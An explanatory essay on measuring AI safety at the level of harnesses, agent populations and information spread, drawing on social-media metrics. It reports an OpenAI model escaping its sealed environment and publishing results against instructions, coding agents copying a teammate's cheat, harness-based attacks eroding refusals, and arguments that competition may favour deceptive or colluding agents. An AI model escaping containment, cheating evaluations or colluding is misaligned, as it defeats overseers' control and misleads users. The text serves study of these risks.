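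When a score covers more than a single output, it can be unclear which system the score describes. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and repeated turns. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They counted a request as a failure if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of plain requests by itself, and on 20%, 24% and 72% in three of the harnesses. In the other two it failed on 2% and 4%, a difference of one request.

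The newest model Lee and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Luna, did no worse on plain requests in any harness than it did alone. But under an automated attack, its failure rate rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30% in the harnesses. The model's weights were identical throughout, and Lee and colleagues don't yet know which parts of the harnesses made the difference.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found smaller effects in a much larger experiment, with 60,112 scored answers from six models. Two of the three harnesses lowered the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, but it also tended to lose the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so some of that drop may come from the test format. The averages also conceal large differences between models. On questions that test whether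 a model flatters users, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras tested everyday qualities such as bias and truthfulness, while Lee and colleagues tested refusals of dangerous requests, which may explain much of the difference in size. Both say evaluators have to test each combination of model and harness, and Lee and colleagues would also repeat the test whenever the instructions or tools change. Pre-release scores therefore carry over to other setups less well than the argument for them implies, and a population of agents from many companies has far more combinations than anyone will test.

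In principle, an evaluator could treat the whole population as one large agent and score its joint record, but Franco and Gershenson point out that the agents may belong to different parties, each with a monitor that sees only its own. A score for a run also covers only what happens during that run. OpenAI's long-running model had instructions to post some results only on the company's Slack, but it got out of its sealed-off environment and published them on GitHub, as an entry in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. A judge reading that run could mark the violation, and OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The technique they copied was a harmless improvement, but if it had been a way to cheat, the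 six copies would still have been outside the run that OpenAI scored.

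## The case for measuring what spreads, or how agents interact

Most critics of per-output measurement want to add to it rather than abolish it, but they disagree about what to add. Some would measure outcomes across a whole population, such as how much false material people read or how long a public agency takes to answer its mail. Others would measure the rules under which agents interact.

### Outcomes across a population

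Volume alone can do harm. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a government agency that must accept public comments. The effort of writing a comment used to keep the number low enough for staff to read. With a language model, one person can send thousands of different, plausible comments with almost no effort. Each comment complies with the model's usage policy, so a judge would give it a harm score of zero.

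Suppose the staff can read 1,000 comments a week and 900 arrive. If AI tools raise the number to 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a week, and after a year a new comment waits six months to be read. Weighting by exposure doesn't help here, just as it didn't in the bank example. The evaluator has to measure the agency itself, for instance its backlog or the share of genuine comments that somebody reads. The agency could use AI to sort the comments, but then the sorting program determines whose comments get read, which is another case of selection.

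Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues infer that safety research needs to test institutions as well as models. They think better alignment, meaning training that makes a model act as the people it serves would want, would reduce some of the seven risks they list, such as chatbots that flatter people into firmer beliefs. It would not reduce flooding, and it may worsen another risk, because the training that makes answers safe also narrows the range of ideas in them.

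The draft's evidence covers only parts of this argument. In one experiment it cites, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted towards the model's opinions. But its clearest case of an office flooded with requests involves no AI. After the 2020 US election, activists filed so many records requests that election offices, including Maricopa County's in Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. The draft gives no figures for an agency before and after AI-written comments arrived, so the size of the effect is unknown.

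Hammond and colleagues are more concerned with selection among the AI systems themselves. Developers, customers and regulators decide which models people use, copy or ban. If those decisions depend on how an agent does relative to its rivals, one agent gains when another loses, and selection may favour aggressive or deceptive agents. Most of this is conjecture, and they present it as such, using "plausible" and "could" throughout. They draw on human evolution and on small game-playing agents, one of which learned to manipulate others over a shared communication channel.

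Proponents' main evidence from language models is a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes. Agents played a repeated game in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each is tempted not to, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. An evaluator would have to run the game over several generations to discover the decline. But all three models played by the same rules, so the experiment is also evidence that the choice of model matters.

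Hammond and colleagues also ran a small experiment on copying. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite they asked it ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the decline were even, each rewrite would lose roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which might look tolerable in a test of a single rewrite. In the Price equation, this whole decline counts as transmission rather than selection, because every article went through every rewrite. Some of the loss may be harmless, since a humorous version can leave out a detail without getting anything wrong.

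### Does competition favour harmful traits?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the much stronger claim that natural selection will probably make the most influential AI agents selfish. He argues that AI agents meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because agents vary, developers carry features over from one generation to the next, and some agents spread more than others. He adds that natural selection tends to favour selfishness. If he is right, it isn't enough for some developers to build safe agents, because less scrupulous agents from other developers will outcompete them.

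He illustrates this with the instructions companies give their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also take an illegal shortcut on the rare occasions when one would be profitable. It therefore does slightly better over time, and other companies copy it.

"Selfish" here describes an agent's effects and doesn't require any motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to traits that expand AI's influence to people's detriment. Its examples include an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand.

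Hendrycks argues mostly from biology and from two stories he labels hypothetical. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks why Hendrycks reaches such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have so many.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. A process can meet those conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. AI engineers foresee some effects of a change, borrow features from rivals and replace whole designs at once. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which people choose which animals breed and may choose the docile ones. Even fierce competition between companies could favour obedient agents if customers want obedience.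 They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced without human supervision, or went "feral", could be a grave danger.

Hendrycks expects a positive covariance between an agent's spread and its harmfulness, while Boudry and Friederich think customers could make it negative. Much depends on what customers can check. A breeder can tell whether a dog bites, but a customer who sees only finished work may be unable to tell an honest agent from one that cheats and hides it. Selecting for good results could then favour the agent that cheats, even though every customer would prefer an honest one. Neither side has measured which agents customers keep or how those agents behave, so the sign of the covariance is still unknown.

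### From outcomes to rules

Even a well-measured outcome can have an unclear cause. In 2024, deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading on social media in Taiwan. The country passed a law that made platforms liable for unsolicited deepfakes, required labels on unsigned advertisements and slowed down services that did not comply. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Another government would want to know which of the three measures worked, or whether something else caused the fall, but the 94% figure doesn't show this.

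Pierucci and colleagues find tallies of group behaviour insufficient because what an observer sees in a real deployment mixes the effects of the platform, the models, human intervention and timing. They propose studying the local exchanges in which one agent's output becomes another's input, a level of analysis they call "agentic microphysics". The name adapts a phrase of the philosopher Michel Foucault, who explained large-scale power through many small, local relations. A designer can usually set the conditions of these exchanges, including visibility, turn order, memory, who can address whom and in what format, how soon outputs appear, which tools agents have and how the system scores their actions.

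The accompanying method, "generative safety", has five stages. Pierucci and colleagues mention the risk of pricing agents keeping prices high together, which can serve as an example.

1. The researcher identifies the risk, here collusion on prices.
2. She writes down which local rules might be enough to produce it, precisely enough to program them. She might suppose that it takes only a few sellers who can see one another's past prices.
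3. She builds that market in a simulation and checks whether high prices emerge. She then varies one rule at a time, for instance by hiding past prices or adding sellers, to find where the effect starts and stops.
4. She tries out remedies in the same simulation. Pierucci and colleagues cite work on collusion in which telling agents not to collude could fail when collusion paid, while enforcement from outside the agents reduced it.
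5. She compares her results with data from real markets. If they disagree, her rules were incomplete, her settings were wrong or something else affected the real data.

The approach comes from social science, where researchers explain a pattern by "growing" it from simple rules. In Thomas Schelling's classic 1971 model, mild preferences about neighbours were enough to produce strongly segregated neighbourhoods. The method's main weakness is that it shows only that certain rules are sufficient to produce a pattern, when other rules, such as discriminatory lending, could produce the same pattern.

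Pierucci and colleagues therefore require an explanation to generate the pattern, identify the process behind it and fit evidence from outside the simulation. Their own demonstration, the 48-item news feed, covers the first three stages of the method but does not yet meet the requirement for outside evidence.

### How much depends on who speaks first?

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further than Pierucci and colleagues. They claim that topology, meaning who sees whose output, in what order, and how the system combines the results, determines safety. They say the models' size and alignment do not determine safety but do affect how strong the effects are.

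Bajaj and colleagues tested groups of agents on 5,760 invented credit applications, which covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents running the same model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the sequential version, each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers then changed the order of the roles, which can be arranged in 24 ways.

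| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

With the same applicants, instructions and model, a lender could approve a fifth more or fewer applicants by changing the order in which the agents speak. Reordering also changed which role made the final decision, but approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first, which suggests that the opening opinion accounted for much of the difference.

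The claim about size doesn't fit these figures. The gap between the lowest and highest approval rates is 59 percentage points for the small model and about 22 for the two large ones. Size also mattered in the parallel version, where four agents judged each application independently and a fifth combined their verdicts. The small model approved 98.3% of applicants, including about 95% of those with low credit scores, so it barely distinguished good risks from bad ones. The 70-billion-parameter model approved 81.7% of applicants, including 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

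The experiment can't test the claim about alignment, because Bajaj and colleagues kept the agents' instructions fixed and never compared well-aligned agents with badly aligned ones. They reply that the agents were identical in both orders, so the agents can't explain the difference in results. That is correct, but it shows only that order has an effect, and alignment could have an equally large one. The results on order also measure approvals rather than harm. Approving 93% of applicants is worse than approving 72% only if the additional borrowers can't repay.

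Bajaj and colleagues also report that agents running large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake. Agents running the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. They interpret this as herding, but some of the agreement might have another cause, because four copies of a capable model may reach the same answer independently. Comparing it with the agreement among the independent agents in the parallel version would help distinguish herding from coincidental agreement.

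Vaid's experiment with coding teams gives a better idea of how rules and models combine, because it varied both. Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat led nearly all the GPT-5.6 Luna agents to cheat, but none of the Claude Opus 5.5 agents, so changing the model removed the problem under the same rules. Bajaj and colleagues are right that a developer should test a group of agents in several arrangements, but their evidence gives no reason to stop testing the agents themselves.

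### Effects along a supply chain

The agents in these experiments all belong to one researcher, but a commercial AI product often combines AI and non-AI parts from several companies. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that evaluators should examine how these parts affect one another. They use "cascade" to mean the build-up of such effects along a supply chain, which can happen without anything spreading to a wider audience. Elsewhere in this subject, the word means the tree of copies that grows from one output.

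In one example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental-health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a classifier from an outside supplier flags the combined text as a crisis. The company's server adds a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes a caring reply. The company ends up with a formal report on an employee who was having a stressful day. A judge who scored only the reply might find nothing wrong.

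Testing the whole product would reveal the unnecessary report but might not reveal why it happened. The classifier may be too sensitive, or it may work well until the database supplies a lot of information about late nights. Neumann and Singh therefore want evaluators to complement tests of models by tracing data from one part to the next and trying different combinations of parts. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment showing how often such effects cause serious harm.

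### Timing, realism and responsibility

Measurements of population outcomes can come too late to be useful. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and measuring those losses could not have prevented them. Hammond and colleagues note that trading algorithms contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it.

The usual reply is to simulate the population first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would use simulated citizens and officials to find out, for example, how many AI-written comments an agency can receive before it can no longer tell what the public wants. Rules of interaction suit simulation because a designer chooses them before any agent runs and can test several versions.

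But a simulation may not resemble the deployment. Hammond and colleagues point out that a simulation must be detailed enough to make predictions and simple enough to analyse. Large populations of the most advanced agents would cost too much to run, so they suggest training smaller models to stand in for them. The credit experiment shows how a smaller model can mislead. In the parallel version, a lender who tested the system with an untrained small model would have expected a 98% approval rate, but the rate with the large model was 82%. Some populations may also be inherently hard to predict. In mathematical models of agents that learn from one another, behaviour can become chaotic as the number of agents grows, so tiny initial differences lead to very different results. Hammond and colleagues know of no such chaos in today's most advanced AI systems.

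Pierucci and colleagues rely on their fifth stage, the comparison with real data, to catch unrealistic simulations. For a new kind of deployment, those data don't exist until the agents are running. A developer could check the simulation against a small release first, but a small release wouldn't show effects that appear only in large populations. Simulations may be more dependable for comparing two designs than for predicting how much harm either will do, though researchers would need to check that against real deployments too.

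Another objection is that no single party is accountable for a population's results. Hammond and colleagues note that it is often unclear who is liable for harm by even one agent, because neither its developer nor its user may have had reason to expect the harm. When several agents are involved, a court that can settle this must still divide responsibility among the parties behind them. Existing law offers some help with the division through joint and several liability, which lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties.

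Measuring the rules partly answers this objection, because someone often controls those rules, as a social network controls its feed. The answer is weaker where agents from many companies interact on the open internet, and in supply chains like the chatbot's, where each company typically sees only its own part.

Developers may also be reluctant to test their agents together because that could expose commercial secrets to competitors. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests, for example through their AI safety institutes.

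## Measuring exposure, concentration and amplification

Anyone who wants to measure what spreads among AI agents can borrow methods that social media companies and their critics developed to study human users. Some platforms publish the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Researchers have added measures of how unevenly attention is distributed and how much of it results from a ranking program.

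### The share of views that break the rules

Facebook's "prevalence" measure is the percentage of all content views on the platform that are views of content that violates its rules. Staff estimate it by sampling views instead of posts and labelling the content shown (Facebook, 2019). The company compares this to air-quality monitoring, which measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

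In the earlier notation, prevalence is exposure-weighted harm, E[*wh*] / E[*w*], where *w* is the number of views a post gets and *h* is 1 if the post breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The reviewer still judges one post at a time, as in an AI safety test, and only the weights differ. If one of four posts breaks a rule and gets 10 of the 1,000 total views, the per-output rate is 25% and the prevalence is 1%.

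YouTube's "violative view rate" is the same measure for videos. Because violations are rare, a plain random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless views. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, describes how YouTube samples riskier videos more heavily. A classifier scores videos for risk, and YouTube divides views into five groups, four by score and one for videos without a score. People review the sampled videos, and YouTube weights each group's result by that group's share of all views so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate.

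Barnett tried the method on an invented population in which 0.2% of views were of content that broke the rules. With 4,000 sampled views a day, the daily estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a plain random sample of the same size. Averaging the daily estimates over three months reduces the margin of error to about 0.01 points. Pinterest measures prevalence daily. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) cut the cost further by having a language model label the sample.

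The published rates are low. Violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Both figures had risen by 0.05 percentage points since the end of 2025, which Meta attributes to world events. Nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube's rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because Meta reports each kind of violation separately, while YouTube combines nearly all of them and leaves out spam.

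Prevalence has weaknesses, but it is more informative than the number of posts a platform removes. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that removals of hate speech can go up because there is more hate speech, because moderators are working harder or because the rules have changed.

Measuring exposure by views requires deciding what counts as a view. Barnett describes YouTube as counting anyone who watches for any length of time, while Twitter's researchers have counted a view only if at least half of a post was on screen for half a second. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube is changing how it counts views*, reports that YouTube's public view counts will soon register a view the moment a video starts, in every format. If people tend to click away from harmful videos within seconds, a measure that counts every start gives those videos more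 weight than one that counts only viewers who stay. Google said that an earlier change of this kind, for short videos, did not affect its transparency figures.

The rate can also change without any change in what viewers see. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and its violative view rate rose slightly as a result, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. In late 2025 the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* acknowledges that YouTube's margins of error don't account for reviewers' mistakes. An evaluator who replaces one judging model with another should expect similar jumps in the measured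 rate.

A platform-wide percentage can also hide harm that falls on a few people. After Meta relaxed its moderation, hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied, in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both statements can be true, because 23,000 extra comments would barely change a percentage based on all the views on a platform of that size. To detect such a change, an evaluator would have to calculate prevalence separately for the people most likely to be targets.

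Low prevalence may mean that there is little harmful content or that few people see it. In the last quarter of 2019, 64.7% of the videos that YouTube removed after its automated systems flagged them had no views. Those videos add nothing to the violative view rate, which is right for a measure of what viewers see. But a company whose model had generated the videos would want to know about all of them, so it would need a count that isn't weighted by views.

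### How unevenly attention falls

Economists have many measures of how unequally people share income, and the same formulas work for exposure. The simplest is the top share, the percentage of all exposures that go to the most-seen 1% (or 10%) of outputs. The Gini coefficient uses the whole distribution. With *N* outputs, *w*ᵢ exposures for output *i* and an average of *w̄* exposures each,

*G* = (the sum of |*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ| over all pairs *i*, *j*) / (2*N*²*w̄*),

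where the sum counts each pair in both orders. The coefficient is 0 when every output gets the same exposure. When one output gets everything it is 1 − 1/*N*, as *A complex systems perspective of news recommender systems* notes, so for ten outputs it can't exceed 0.9.

Suppose ten outputs have 9,000 exposures in total. If each has 900, the top 10%, which is one output, has 10% of the exposures, and the Gini coefficient is 0. If one output has 8,100 and the others have 100 each, the top 10% has 90% of the exposures. The most-seen output differs from each of the other nine by 8,000, so the differences add up to 18 × 8,000 = 144,000 when each pair is counted in both orders. Dividing by 2 × 10² × 900 = 180,000 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.8.

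| How ten outputs divide 9,000 exposures | Share of the top 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 900 each | 10% | 0 |
| 4,500 for one, 500 for each of the other nine | 50% | 0.4 |
| 4,500 for each of two, none for the other eight | 50% | 0.8 |
| 8,100 for one, 100 for each of the other nine | 90% | 0.8 |
| 9,000 for one, none for the other nine | 100% | 0.9 |

Top share is 50% in both middle rows, even though every output has some readers in one row and eight outputs have none in the other. The Gini coefficient distinguishes these two cases, but it is 0.8 both when two outputs split the readers equally and when a single output dominates.

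Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, compared seven measures of inequality on Twitter's own data. They counted the views, likes, replies and other responses received by each of more than 100 million people who had posted in August 2021. For every type of response, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1% of these people received more than 70% of the total.

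They then rated each measure on whether non-experts could understand it, how stable it was when they resampled the authors, and how clearly it separated more and less unequal distributions, among other criteria. The top share did best. Its one failure was that researchers can't calculate it for the whole platform from the figures for separate groups, since an author in the top 1% of a small group may be nowhere near the top overall. The Gini coefficient passed that test, as did the Atkinson index, which lets researchers choose how much weight to give those with the least. But most people would struggle to interpret a change of 0.02 in either. Ratios such as the top fifth's share divided by the bottom fifth's did badly because, for everything except views, the bottom fifth received nothing, so the ratio required dividing by zero.

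The figures depend heavily on what the researcher counts. The 20 web domains with the most views on Facebook got only about 0.3% of views in its main feed in late 2025, and Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) says that even the most-seen posts make up a small fraction of what Americans see there. This is compatible with the Twitter result because the top 1% there was about a million authors. In a population of AI agents, the unit could be the output, the agent or the underlying model. If a thousand agents got equal attention but 900 of them ran the same model, the Gini coefficient across agents would be 0, yet a fault in that model would reach nearly everyone.

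None of these measures contains *h*, so they don't measure harm by themselves. Suppose one of the ten outputs is harmful in the case where one output has 8,100 exposures and the others have 100 each. If the harmful output is the popular one, it receives 90% of exposures; if it is one of the others, it receives 1.1%. The Gini coefficient is 0.8 and the per-output rate is 10% either way. Spreading attention evenly would bring the harmful share of exposures to 10%, which is a reduction in the first case but an increase in the second. Lazovich and colleagues accept that their measures work best where less inequality is clearly an improvement, which isn't the case for harm.

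An evaluator can use concentration to decide which outputs to judge most carefully. When one output has 90% of the exposures, a mistake in judging it affects the total more than mistakes about all the other outputs combined.

### Amplification compared with what?

Prevalence and concentration describe where attention went, without identifying what sent it there. Claims about amplification try to do that. The usual measure is a ratio,

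exposures under the system / exposures under the baseline,

so the post in the earlier example, with 5,000 exposures in a ranked feed and 1,000 in a chronological one, has a ratio of 5. A ratio below 1 means that ranking took exposure away. The ratio conceals how much exposure there is. A feed that raises the harmful share of views from 0.01% to 0.03% has a ratio of 3, while one that raises it from 10% to 12% has a ratio of only 1.2 and does far more damage.

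Politicians have started to use the word "amplification" in draft laws, usually without defining it. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) found that people use the word in three senses, and raised objections to each.

The ratio measures amplification in the counterfactual sense, in which a platform amplifies a post if the post would have reached fewer people under a different design. Researchers could calculate it for politicians' posts on Twitter because the company had kept 1% of users on a chronological feed. Most platforms have no such group, so someone would have to simulate the alternative, including how people would have changed what they posted. There is also no obvious alternative to simulate. A chronological list of everything new on YouTube or Spotify would be useless, and even on Twitter such a list favors people who post often and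 does nothing to stop spam. A court would also need to decide whether to count headlines seen, links clicked or posts shared, and how large a difference matters.

Others use "amplified" to mean only that a platform showed something. Defining amplification as promoting one thing at the expense of another is no narrower, because attention is limited and showing any post takes attention away from others. Stray and colleagues warn that a law against amplifying certain content, in this sense, would amount to a ban on that content and could make a platform liable for merely failing to suppress it.

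The remaining sense of amplification concerns user control. A platform amplifies content in this sense when it shows users what they didn't ask for, or shows it for reasons they can't understand. One US bill exempted feeds sorted in obvious ways, such as by date, and results that a user "specifically searches for". But someone who searches for "politics" and gets conspiracy theories about politicians may or may not have wanted them. People also use recommendation systems so that they don't have to ask for each item. Even with a simple sorting rule, the results can be hard to explain because they also depend on what millions of users do.

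Stray and colleagues would replace the word "amplification" with a specific statement, for example that a post had a certain percentage more reach in one system than it would have had in another. A year later, in *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), they defined "relative algorithmic amplification" for researchers as the change in distribution when one algorithm replaces another and users' behaviour stays the same. Anyone reporting it has to specify the content, the baseline and the period, and should count views rather than likes or shares, which depend more on users.

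Holding users' behaviour constant is the hard part. Users learn what a new algorithm rewards and change what they post, which took three to six months in some experiments. If a platform gives half its users the new algorithm, those users still talk to the other half, so the comparison group changes too.

### Baselines with a history

Even a well-run comparison with a chronological feed can understate amplification. Lum and Lazovich (2023), in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that such a feed shows posts from accounts a user follows, and that the platform helped determine which accounts those are. If its ranking, search results or "who to follow" suggestions favoured certain accounts for years, those accounts gained followers and now do well in the chronological feed too. Dividing by the chronological baseline then cancels out this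 past favouritism.

Lum and Lazovich demonstrated this in a simulation with 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution. The ranking program showed each user the most relevant posts but gave a few accounts an undeserved boost. Users had a 5% chance of following any account they were shown. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich calculated the ratio of the favoured accounts' exposure in the ranked feed to their exposure in a chronological one. If the earlier rounds had been unbiased, a large boost produced a ratio of about four. If the same boost had been in place from the start, the ratio was 1, whatever the size of the boost. When they reduced the boost after the first 50 rounds, the ratio could fall below 1, so the ranking appeared to disadvantage accounts that it was still favouring.

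Real users don't follow accounts at random, as Lum and Lazovich acknowledge, so the simulation can't show how large the error is on any actual platform. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the simulation's details, and it applies to another proposed measure too. *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms* (Wisniak and Belli, 2024) proposes "nutrition labels" for public figures, one of which would report exposure relative to the number of followers. An account with 10,000 followers and 50,000 views has five views per follower. If earlier promotion had brought it another 40,000 followers, the same 50,000 views would come to one per follower, and the label would look unremarkable.

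Lum and Lazovich suggest doing without a neutral baseline. For harmful content, they would count how often people see it, whatever the cause. For unfair treatment of groups, they consider auditing each component of the platform for bias, though they warn that fair components can still combine into an unfair system. They also consider tracking how unequal exposure is across groups, along with reader satisfaction, so that a platform can't equalize exposure by showing people things they don't want.

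Counting exposures is the right place to start when measuring harm, and prevalence already does this. But an exposure count doesn't show what caused the exposures, so a designer choosing between two feeds still has to compare them, which doesn't require calling either one neutral. The comparison shows which feed will lead to less harm from now on, but not how much of the past harm the platform caused.

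### Rerunning a population of agents

Unlike Twitter's researchers, those who work with AI agents can restart the same population from the same point, with empty memories and no followers, and leave out the likes or the ranking. The feed's effects in one run can't carry over into the other, which removes the problem that Lum and Lazovich describe. Because the runs are separate, agents in one also can't influence the comparison group in the other.

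In an experiment in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, people voted on stories shown in different orders. A random order spread attention evenly, so the Gini coefficient of the votes reflected only how appealing the stories were. Sorting by popularity, or always using the same order, made the votes much more unequal, and the difference from the random condition measures how much inequality the ordering added.

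The amplification ratio still depends on the choice of baseline, however. If Pierucci and colleagues had removed only the likes and had not reshuffled their 48-item feed, the same top items would have won in both runs. The ratio would have been close to 1 even though the order of the feed was steering nearly every choice. Researchers who rerun a population "without the social signal" therefore have to say which signal they removed and what they left in place.

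She also has to decide whether the agents may react to what gets likes. If they write new posts in each run, the ratio includes any resulting change in what they write, which makes it the right figure for predicting total harm. To isolate the ranking program's effect, she would give both runs the same fixed set of outputs. Either way, the result applies only to runs of the length she tested.

Exposure may be harder to define for agents than for people. Software can log every document that enters an agent's working text, but an agent that loads 200 messages may use only three of them. Counting all 200 as exposures is like counting every video that starts to play as a view. A rerun also can't erase what the model learned in training, which may include a bias towards whatever was popular on the platforms its training text came from. That bias would be present in every run, so it would cancel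 out of the ratio, as old favouritism does on Twitter. Running the same test with several models would give some idea of how large the bias is, unless they all learned it from the same text.

Once agents are at work on the open internet, nobody can restart them. Their memories, contacts and reputations then carry the effects of earlier rankings, so their present state, like that of people, is not a clean baseline for measuring amplification. A developer who expects to need one has to record it before launch.

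## Measuring cascades and virality

A post can reach 5,000 people because one popular account shared it or because many small accounts passed it on. The exposure count is the same in both cases, but in the second the post may still be spreading. Researchers distinguish the two by studying the cascade, the tree of copies that grows from one original output.

### Rebuilding the tree

Records of sharing usually list who posted something and when, but not where each person found it, so researchers have to infer how it spread from person to person. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, did this for about a billion cascades on Twitter. They took web links to news stories, videos, images and petitions that people had posted between July 2011 and June 2012. If none of the accounts a user followed had already posted the same link, they counted the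 user's post as the start of a new cascade. Otherwise, they treated the followed account that had shared the link most recently as the source, unless the user had credited someone else.

Suppose Ana posts a link, and Ben, Carla, Dev and Ela repost it in that order without naming a source. Each of them follows everyone who posted earlier. If each repost is credited to the most recent poster that the user follows, the result is a chain from Ana to Ben to Carla to Dev to Ela. Platforms' own data typically produce a star instead, with all four reposts credited to Ana, as DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) point out in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*.

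Goel and colleagues estimate that they identified the right source for about 95% of posts. In three-quarters of cases, the user had pressed the retweet button or named a source. For the rest, they assumed the source was the most recent sharer. When they tested this assumption on retweets with a known source, it was right 79% of the time.

### Size, depth, breadth and structural virality

The size of a cascade is the number of posts in it, including the original. Its depth is the number of steps from the original to the furthest copy, and its breadth is the largest number of copies at any one step. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of posts, where distance means the number of links on the shortest path between them. For *n* posts with distances *d*ᵢⱼ, it is

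(the sum of *d*ᵢⱼ over all pairs *i*, *j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where the sum counts each pair in both orders.

Five posts make ten pairs. In the star, Ana's post is one link from each of the other four, and the remaining six pairs are two links apart, so the average distance is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 1.6. In the chain, four pairs are one link apart, three are two apart, two are three apart and one is four apart, so the average is 20 / 10 = 2.0.

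| Five posts arranged as | Depth | Breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A star: Ana's post has four copies | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| A branching tree: Ana's post has two copies, and one of those has two more | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| A chain: each post has one copy, until the last | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |

The gap in structural virality between a star and a chain widens as cascades grow. With 100 posts, a chain has a structural virality of 33.7 and a star has 1.98, and a star stays below 2 at any size.

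Depth alone is a poor measure of viral spread because a huge broadcast with one long branch is deep even though nearly everyone got the post from the same account. Average depth fails when a post passes through a long chain before a celebrity shares it, because most copies are then far from the original. Structural virality works in both cases, but it can also mislead, such as when a long chain connects two large broadcasts.

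Goel and colleagues found that cascades on Twitter averaged only 1.3 posts, and about one in 4,000 reached 100. Even among image and video cascades with 10,000 reposts or more, the median structural virality was below 3. The median for petitions was higher, at 7 to 8. Size and structural virality were almost unrelated for images and videos and only weakly related for news. Most of what people call "going viral" on Twitter was therefore closer to broadcasting.

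### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new copies that each copy produces. In the simplest case, it equals the number of people who see a copy multiplied by the chance that each of them reposts it. If 200 people see each copy and 0.45% of them repost it, *R* is 0.90.

One original then leads to *R* copies on average, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. When *R* is below 1, the expected size of the cascade is

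1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

The expected cascade size is 10 posts at *R* = 0.90 and 20 at *R* = 0.95. In the example, it doubles in this way if one more reader in every 4,000 reposts.

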